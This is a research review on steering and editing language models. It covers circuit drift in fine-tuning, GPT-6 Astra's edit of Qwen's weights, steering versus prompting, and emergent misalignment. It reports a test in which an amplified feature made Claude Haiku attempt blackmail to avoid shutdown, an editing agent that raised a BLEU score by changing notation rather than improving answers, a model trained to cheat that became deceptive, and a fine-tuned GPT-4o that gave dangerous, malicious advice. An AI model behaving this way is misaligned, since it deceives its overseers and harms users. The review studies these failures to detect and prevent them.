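Locating a circuit describes the model before training, and training changes the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed what happens to circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B as the models learn tasks such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of a sentence. Their components are single weight matrices, belonging either to an attention head or to an MLP. At each stage of training they used activation patching to measure how much every connection between components affects the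 output, and added up the changes since the start:

circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect now − effect at the start|

Suppose a task depends on two connections, with effects of 0.6 and 0.1, and training swaps them. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, even if the model's answers stay the same. (Chen and colleagues then rescale the total so that they can compare tasks.)

When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights, the circuits changed a great deal, even on a task where the model was already over 85% accurate before training. Attention heads changed much more than MLPs. Locating the circuit first and freezing everything outside it may therefore freeze components that the trained model would have come to use. Chen and colleagues think that training only located parts has looked successful for editing or removing facts because facts depend mostly on MLPs, which change little.

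Some of the movement may be noise. Circuits found from two samples of the same task agreed less for attention than for MLPs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is still refining what it has learned, but an unreliable method of finding circuits would produce the same pattern and also inflate the measured distance. The movement also doesn't prove that training only the located weights must do worse, because a network may have more than one good way to do a task.

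The arithmetic result is more direct evidence. Located training did best on arithmetic when it left 3,000 to 3,500 components trainable, nearly 80% of the total. Localisation is meant to protect most of the network by training only a small part of it. Training four-fifths of the components is close to ordinary fine-tuning, and the circuit mainly determines which fifth to freeze. A random selection of that size would include about 80% of any circuit, so located training would have to outperform random selections before the result could be attributed to the circuit. Teaching Gemma when to ask required training a similarly large share of its layers.

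### GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues report asking GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, tripled. Takehi and colleagues present this as a model reasoning about what each part of a network computes and rewriting it accordingly, and they expect language models to take over optimising weights.

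The 7.9% score understates Qwen's original ability at mathematics. In its thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, it often repeated the same few lines until it reached the 32,768-token limit. This happened on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33.1% after it. Qwen's documentation warns about these loops.

Astra's logs show how it made the edit, and Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, goes through the steps:

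1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned productively, and the other was a version of it stuck in a loop.
2. It averaged the residual stream over the looping texts and over the productive ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.
3. It edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. If wⱼ is the fixed vector that neuron j writes to the stream, Astra changed it to wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u.

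Setting α to 1 removes the direction, as before. The final edit used α = 6, so a neuron that had pushed towards looping with strength 1 now pushed away from it with strength 5. Astra applied this edit to the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote most along u in looping text. On practice problems, accuracy was about 9% before any edit, 33% with α = 1 on every neuron, and 55% with the final edit. Using a random direction gave 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered.

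### Steering that depends on context

Two weeks later a group at the University of California, San Diego, published a reanalysis. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a form of activation steering. If a is the list of neuron activations in an edited layer, the layer's output changes like this:

Wa becomes Wa + (v·a)u

where vⱼ is −α(u·wⱼ) for the edited neurons and zero for the rest. This is the rank-one edit again. Unlike in ordinary steering, the strength of the push, v·a, depends on which neurons are active, so it can be large in a loop and small elsewhere. Wang and colleagues improved the result by training v, which they call a sensing vector, and keeping u fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers did, which is a genuinely useful discovery.

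Astra also had help with the diagnosis, because the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, though not how to fix it. A table of the experiments in Honnibal (2026), *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, shows that Astra wrote Python programs for the Qwen edit and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems or texts, so it did not work from the raw weights alone.

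So Astra's edit required a little knowledge of the mechanism. It depended on knowing which direction accompanies looping and which neurons write that direction, which is more than a plain steering vector requires. It did not require knowing why Qwen starts to loop or which later components respond to the direction.

Even the neurons could be chosen by a routine calculation. Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, and finding v took about eight hours of trial and error. Barry replaced the search for v with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which finds the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by a set amount and leaves productive ones almost untouched. This took a few minutes. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. Barry then dropped Astra's texts as well and got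 a direction by running a simple repetition detector over Qwen's own answers. That version scored 47.8%, though it still used the two layers that Astra had chosen.

### Simpler ways to stop the loops

Switching off thinking mode gave roughly the same result as editing 131,072 weights. Qwen's developers ship the model with this mode off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model, used that way, scored 44% to 52% within the same token limit.

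Ordinary training also works. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on correct answers that Qwen had written. He chose the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change would most improve the training score. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy in thinking mode rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and fifty examples were enough.

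Location mattered in this experiment, since training 1,398 weights at random positions gave only 16.3%. But the right weights could be found from gradients, without tracing a circuit, and they were far from Astra's. They were mostly in the first three layers and acted on inputs that hardly vary, so changing them amounts to adding a constant. Syed matched the accuracy of one such edit by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model. The repair works about as well in the first three layers as in layers 15 and 19, which is similar to Hase's finding about facts.

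Which of the two edits is better depends on how long Qwen may think. Under the original test conditions, Syed's edit scored higher at every limit up to 16,000 tokens (39.5% against 6.7% at 4,000), while Astra's scored higher at 32,000 (52.1% against about 45.7%). The best result so far, 62.2%, came from adding ordinary training to the located edit, by combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's. That is above the range reported for the unedited model with thinking off, so changing the weights can help.

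None of this taught Qwen any mathematics. When Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Their best evidence for repair by reading weights comes from a network of 172,000 weights that drives a simulated car. The car kept getting stuck. Astra read the raw weights and a recording of one failed attempt, without running the network or any code, and changed 3.5% of the weights. This raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Qwen is more than 4,000 times larger, and no experiment on a language model relied on reading the raw weights in this way.

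### A higher score without better answers

Another test of automated editing shows that a measured improvement can also come from the wrong cause. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. The agent had to raise the model's BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how closely the wording of an answer, here its notation, matches a reference.

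In three separate runs, the agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights, and the score on new second-order equations rose by 24% to 32%. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect, and neither did asking for the reference notation in the prompt, even with examples. The agent had mostly taught the model to write C_{1} instead of C_1. The edited models got no more of these equations right, although the higher scores would usually count as a clear success for targeted editing over a behavioural baseline. When Koltcov and colleagues substituted the answers back into the equations, 76% to 83% were correct, compared with 81% before the edits.

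Each of the three runs edited a different part of the network. One changed neurons in layers 15 and 19, another changed neurons in the last of the network's 28 layers (layer 27, counting from zero), and the third changed only two rows of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors.

On a second task, sorting Reddit comments into seven emotions, the model's score on new comments rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. The score is an average over the seven classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard regression classifier scored 0.424 when the researchers wrote it into the weight rows the agent had picked. The agent's knowledge of the network was therefore useful for choosing which rows to edit, but an ordinary statistical method could supply the values. Koltcov and colleagues did not test whether an automatic search could have found those rows as well.

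## Steering a concept, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The agents that edited Qwen's weights were each trying to raise a particular score. People who steer a model often have looser goals, such as making it bring up a topic, take on a tone or stop flattering its users. Prompting is a strong alternative to internal methods for these goals, because anyone can ask the model for the behaviour they want.

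### From two averages to a vector

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition. A researcher collects questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the residual stream at the answer token in the two runs, the steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

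v = (1/N) × the sum of (a⁺ − a⁻)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs have in common, such as the subject of the question. It keeps the behaviour and anything else that consistently differs between the two answers. If the answer that shows the behaviour were always option A, v would partly represent the letter A, so researchers shuffle the options. They then add αv to the model's stream as it runs.

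A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without any labelled pairs. Each of its features has a fixed direction d and an activation z, which measures how strongly the feature is present at the current token. Someone who wants to steer towards baseball searches the features' labels, which a language model has usually written after reading the texts that activate each feature most, and picks one about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the next step, known as clamping. It replaces z with a fixed value α, rebuilds the activations from the features, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

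h becomes h + (α − z)d

With α = 10, clamping adds 7d at a token where the feature's activation is already 3, and 10d at a token where it is 0. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering, except that the amount added varies from token to token.

Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude in 2024 by clamping the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature to a high value, which showed that the feature affects what the model writes. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that Anthropic did not systematically measure the effect or compare it with other methods. An instruction to mention the bridge at every opportunity might have worked just as well.

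### AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) made this comparison on a large scale, using two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each test covers 500 concepts, taken from descriptions of features in the models' sparse autoencoders. This choice should have given the autoencoders an advantage. Each method must work a concept into answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem. In the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept.

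A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A model that ignores the question and talks only about baseball therefore scores zero.

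These are the benchmark's results for Gemma 2 9B, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reproduce them in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. The two columns are for concepts from different layers.

| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a low-rank change to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a steering vector | 0.630 | 0.401 |
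| LoRA | Fine-tunes a low-rank addition to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages | Adds an untrained steering vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | Amplifies the feature for the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting scored more than three times as high as the difference of averages and more than five times as high as the autoencoder features, but its score was still only a little over half the maximum of 2.

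Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a feature represents baseball. It matters less to someone choosing a method of control, since most models people use have also been trained to follow instructions.

### Success against coherence

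Stronger steering makes the concept appear more often but damages the text, which eventually turns into repetition. Bhalla and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They steered towards ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They counted steering as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of each text, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model.

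The best internal methods used the logit lens in reverse, pushing the activations towards a state that the model's output weights would decode as "coffee". This succeeded about 50% of the time while the text stayed close to its normal coherence, or about 60% with a trained version of the lens. Asking for the topic in the prompt did better than any internal method in the three models that could follow instructions. Prompting also generally did better on the harder targets of religious language, gendered language and writing in French.

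Some of the failures are easy to see in the output. When Bhalla and colleagues amplified a yoga feature in Gemma, the model wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was "a yoga class in a tree".

The same experiment shows that a method can detect a topic accurately but steer poorly. Linear probes distinguished sentences about each topic from other sentences with 100% accuracy. But when a probe's direction was added to the activations, producing the topic required much larger changes than with the lens methods, and the text was less coherent. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had picked up incidental patterns in their training sentences. They attribute the weak performance of autoencoder features to poor labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans.

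### Better features and trained vectors

Arad and colleagues argue that researchers had been choosing features on the wrong evidence, the texts that activate them. Those texts show what a feature responds to, which may be quite different from what it makes the model write. They therefore give each feature an output score. They multiply the feature's direction by the output weights to find the 20 tokens it should promote. Then they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measure how far the most promoted of those tokens rises in rank and probability.

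One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and amplifying it at the right strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Features with high output scores are mostly in the last third of the network.

On AxBench, the features with output scores of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original results. Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but selecting features explains only part of it. When they reran the benchmark without selection, the averages rose to 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. That rise accounts for three-quarters of the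 gain at layer 31. Dropping a feature doesn't help an operator who needs its concept, but it removes that concept from the average, while the other methods' averages include every concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features whose activity predicted the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They also used Arad's output score and chose a separate strength for each feature. The resulting features scored close to LoRA on AxBench but below prompting. This result, too, covers only the best matches between features and tags. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy either. An autoencoder often splits one concept across several features, so including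 features closely related to a good one can help.

Training the steering vector has brought larger gains. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained it both to add a concept and to suppress it. This substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. When the task was to keep a concept out of the answers, the trained vector also kept working under jailbreak prompts that made a written instruction fail.

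Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from what a successful prompt does inside the model. They ran the same response with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore trained the model to set the strength from the activations themselves:

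h becomes h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Here w and b are trained, and the push is zero wherever w·h + b is negative. The push in Astra's edit to Qwen similarly depended on which neurons were active. Heyman and Vandeputte's best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Studying the model's internals improved control in this case, though they studied the overall effect of a prompt rather than a circuit. The method also needs training examples from a prompt that already works at least some of the time.

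Trained steering has also nearly matched LoRA. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" and 0.914 for LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. These scores can't be compared with those in the table above, which come from longer answers to different instructions.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and traits. For each question, they steered at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other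 answer. They then fitted a straight line relating this difference to steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question. Every set contained some questions with negative slopes, and in several sets almost half the questions had them.

Part of the variation came from the order of the answer options. Although Tan and colleagues had shuffled them, some behaviours were easier to steer when the relevant answer was A and others when it was B. Shuffling keeps the letter out of the average difference, but it doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector in both orders.

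They also added instructions to the prompt after making the vector. Steering usually still worked, but was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. It carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a limitation because operators most need steering where the model would otherwise behave differently.

A follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested vectors made from several kinds of prompt. Every kind raised the average lead, but between 29% and 43% of samples moved the wrong way. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, about half did.

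*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that the best sign of reliable steering was agreement in direction among the differences averaged to make the steering vector. If two pairs of answers give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0). Each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with the average, so the average summarises both well. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average (1, 0), but each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes neither well. Across 36 sets of questions, steering was more reliable when the differences agreed more and when the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the vector.

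An operator can check both before steering, from recorded activations, without understanding the circuit. But the evidence comes from one 2023 model, Llama 2 7B Chat, answering multiple-choice questions.

### A preference for Python

Models that write code tend to use Python when nobody names a language. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) tried to switch this preference to Rust, C# or PHP in ten models. They ablated every attention head and MLP, kept the 12 or 40 that mattered most, and reduced these to a circuit where they could. They then steered each component in the circuit by adding α times the difference between its average outputs on the two kinds of prompt (target language minus Python). At α = 1, this adds the full natural difference.

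Steering made a token of the target language the most likely next token in 9 of 45 combinations of model, language and number of components. Copying the circuit's activations from a run in the target language switched the preference in only 2. Three of the nine successes came at a steering strength (α) of 1, and four needed a strength of at least 4. At higher strengths the output became repetitive. In one model, steering towards C# also put C# code into answers to unrelated prompts. In another, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the researchers found no safe strength for steering towards C#.

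Each test prompt contained a short example and a tag naming the language. Changing both to the target language made the model favour it in all 45 settings. But steering had the harder task, because it had to overcome a prompt that explicitly asked for Python.

In the five models without instruction training, steering worked in none of the 15 settings when the search covered 12 components, but in 6 of 15 when it covered 40. Anyone who had tried only 12 would have concluded that the preference couldn't be steered.

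Together, the study's tables also give some support to looking for circuits. In nine settings, the circuit shifted the preference towards the target language significantly more than random groups of components of the same size. Steering worked in six of those nine, compared with three of the other 36. The three settings that switched at α = 1 had the strongest circuits. Some models appear with both 12 and 40 components, so this is weaker evidence than 45 independent tests would be. Still, a well-located circuit predicted successful steering here better than the location of the sign did in the sign study.

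### What a feature connects to

A feature's connections to later features can also help predict what it will do. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections for the two "green" features, using the weights between features and how often they were active together. The feature that determined the answer about grass connected to features for colour names in several languages, including one that directly promotes the word "green". The other connected mainly to features for hex codes.

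In the wider test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 ranked groups of look-alike features, each group contained one feature that changed the model's answer. The score depends on where Opus placed that feature:

normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of features − 1)

First place scores 0, and second place out of four scores 0.33. Opus averaged 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes barely helped, but adding the later connections instead improved the score to 0.381. The best score, 0.355 with all three kinds of information, is only about as good as second place.

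With so few candidates, a researcher could steer with each one and see what happens. Connections would be more useful for narrowing down thousands of features, or for finding features whose effects appear only in unusual situations.

Goel and colleagues tried the method in one such situation, a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Several of its features seemed to represent desperation, but only one connected to later features about acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Amplifying that feature made Haiku attempt blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. In this single example, the connections correctly indicated which feature to amplify.

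### Steering along a chain of features

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) uses connections between features to steer several layers at once. It links two features in successive layers if they are active on the same inputs and have similar directions. It keeps the links that are more common in texts that show a behaviour than in texts that don't. At each layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the linked features.

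Researchers compared CircuitSteer with other methods, including prompting, on eight tests: reducing toxicity (on two datasets), anger and sycophancy in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A method passed if it reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 on their scale without making the text too unnatural, as measured by how well another model could predict it. CircuitSteer passed all eight tests, the next-best method passed six, and prompting passed four. CircuitSteer was the most consistent method, but it did not always produce the largest reduction. In Llama, it reduced sycophancy by 0.156, compared with 0.202 for a prompt and 0.356 for a method that steers selected attention heads.

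This is a rare case of steering outperforming prompting, but it doesn't show that tracing a circuit was responsible. The researchers describe the links between features as approximations and did not establish that one feature causes the next to activate. When they dropped the requirement that linked features point in similar directions, the text became incoherent on the hardest behaviours. That could be because mismatched vectors interfere with each other, which could happen whether or not the linked features form a real circuit.

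### Several refusal vectors, one circuit

Circuit analysis has done more to explain how steering works than to improve it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that change whether a model refuses a request. They compared steered and unsteered runs in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and estimated how much of a vector's effect passed through each connection. About a tenth of the connections carried 85% of that effect.

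In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared steering vectors made by taking a difference of averages and by two training methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The circuit found for one vector accounted for most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size accounted for less than 10%. This may explain Braun's finding that vectors made from different kinds of prompt point in different directions but work about equally well.

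When Cheng and colleagues held each attention head's weighting of the tokens at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, so the vectors act mainly by changing what the heads copy. Using what they learned from patching, the researchers could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect.

None of this makes the vector more selective. A vector that strengthens refusal also makes a model refuse harmless requests, much as the minus direction changed correct signs along with wrong ones. To avoid that, an operator still needs a way to tell which requests are harmful.

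### Changing an answer or changing a variable

A steered model can give the desired answer without computing it in the usual way. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 3. An edit that changes this total to 7 should make the model answer 9 if the next instruction is to add 2, and 6 if it is to subtract 1. An edit that only pushes the model towards the answer "9" would give 9 in both cases.

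Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped that bit in the activations and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result as the rules required, so the model was computing from the new value.

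Shih and colleagues then examined function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They used a Qwen model for putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model for translating English into Spanish. They compared each vector with the difference in activations between a prompt with correct examples and one with the examples mixed up.

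As a reference, the researchers replaced the activations at the final token with those from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. Replacing them at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of the reference effect. The steering vectors produced 54% of it in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change. When the researchers scaled the vectors down to the size of that change, their effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%. In Qwen, three other directions of the same size worked better than the vector for the task.

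These vectors clearly did not recreate the state that the models normally reach at that layer. Shih and colleagues studied only one task and one layer in each model, and chose them because steering worked well there, so the result may not apply to every steering vector. But the difference matters for reliability, because the rules of the task predict what will happen after any move when the bit is edited, but don't predict what the model will do next when it is pushed hard towards an answer.

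### Steering in weight space

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the idea of subtracting opposites to the model's weights. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the weights of the two copies, steering changes the original weights θ by a multiple k of the difference:

θ becomes θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Whatever both copies learn, such as the format of the training examples, tends to cancel out. Nobody has to know where the behaviour arises or which components produce it.

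The researchers compared weight steering with activation steering, which shifts the model's activations along a vector for the same trait. Weight steering often worked better on questions unlike the training examples. For sycophancy, activation steering was weak, particularly at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. When the model reasoned before answering questions about ethical choices, activation steering caused more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer than weight steering did.

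In another test, the researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions, then asked it harmful questions worded in the same style. To make it refuse these, they used only examples of blatantly harmful requests. Weight steering worked, but activation steering did not. Mixing the same examples into ordinary training also generalised surprisingly well, so the behavioural baseline was competitive here too.

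In a post about the work, the researchers acknowledge that they tested only one kind of activation steering and looked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice questions. In the comments, a reader who tried a variant of the method reported that it scored 19.0 on the reader's own measure, slightly higher than a carefully written prompt (17.4) but lower than eight activation-steering methods.

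## Removing an unintended cue or trait picked up in training

Prompting and fine-tuning work when somebody can tell or show the model what they want. That is difficult when two different rules fit every available example. A model trained on those examples may learn either rule, and testing it on more examples of the same kind won't reveal which, because both rules give the same answers. Someone who inspects the model's features might still be able to tell the rules apart, so internal methods have their clearest potential advantage here.

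### Professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on a training set where every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could get all of these examples right using only gender.

The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers repaired it with a method they call SHIFT:

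1. They split the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much the classifier's answers depended on each feature. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
2. For each feature, they read the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely, then judged whether it had anything to do with profession.
3. They ablated the 55 features that seemed irrelevant. One of these responded to female words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". A feature for "RN" and "nurse" stayed.
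4. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased biographies.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender (man for "professor", woman for "nurse"), so the ideal there is 50%:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
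|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was right on only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses, the combinations missing from its training. SHIFT raised this to 84.5%, and retraining raised it to 91.1%. These figures follow from the first two columns because the four groups are the same size. Adding the columns and subtracting 50 gives the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, which for the original is 61.9 + 87.4 − 50 = 99.3%. For the overall accuracy to be 61.9%, the accuracy on the other two groups must be 24.5%.

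Retraining on the biased biographies didn't bring the problem back, because the gender features stayed ablated and the probe had little left to learn gender from. The retrained probe did about as well as one trained on balanced data, the behavioural remedy, which isn't available in this setting.

Human judgement was a good guide to which features to remove. In the two rows that use balanced labels, the researchers removed whatever most affected the gender score, an effect they couldn't have measured in practice. Removing features this way did no better than removing the features they chose themselves, and removing neurons this way did much worse. They also tried to judge neurons by eye but gave up, because they could interpret almost none of them.

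The keyword probe comes closest to being a simple alternative to the circuit method. It compares each biography's activations with those for 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and it achieved most of the improvement without a circuit. Marks and colleagues did not try deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, although many features in the circuit only detected those words.

SHIFT also depends on a person recognising the unwanted cue. Marks and colleagues say nobody needs to know the cue in advance, but they had put this one into the data themselves, and gender is easy to spot in text. A subtle difference in style between two sources would be harder to spot. The experiment used Pythia-70M, which is about a thousandth the size of the Qwen model in the sign study, and the task was a choice between two labels. A circuit for open-ended behaviour in a large model could have far more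 features than anyone could read. The cue could also survive in the 1–15% of the variation in activations that the autoencoders did not capture.

### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. The training examples were ambiguous because they fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (behave maliciously), and the model had learned some of the broad one.

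*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning. Then they steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

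The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features represent sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens these characters, because they are likely to give those answers, and their other behaviour appears too.

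The persona feature explains why the effects of narrow training spread, but it is not a circuit. Nobody traced what activates it or which later components use it, and Wang and colleagues say circuit-level work may be needed.

Later work broadly supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models, and 20% of the candidate features caused misalignment when amplified. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Llama and Qwen had the fewest such features. In all four models, the rise in a feature's activation did not predict how well it worked for steering, so researchers still have to test each one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before creating any misaligned model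 and compared them with matched random directions. This makes it less likely that the persona is just an after-the-fact description of the damage.

### An early warning

The persona feature was most useful for detection. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. On their 44 prompts, misalignment appeared only when bad examples reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. But the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

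The feature's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the 44 prompts too, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive. Across the models trained on good or bad advice and code, the rise in activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and were comparing models before and after a short round of training. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but somebody would have had to notice it in that list.

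A better behavioural test might have given the same warning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) to answer in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

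Their mixtures were different from OpenAI's, so the two results aren't exactly comparable. Still, the persona feature may have detected misalignment that already existed but that the 44 prompts failed to bring out. A developer who knows what the bad data looks like can write a prompt that resembles it. The feature has an advantage when nobody knows which cue to try, because it was active on ordinary prompts.

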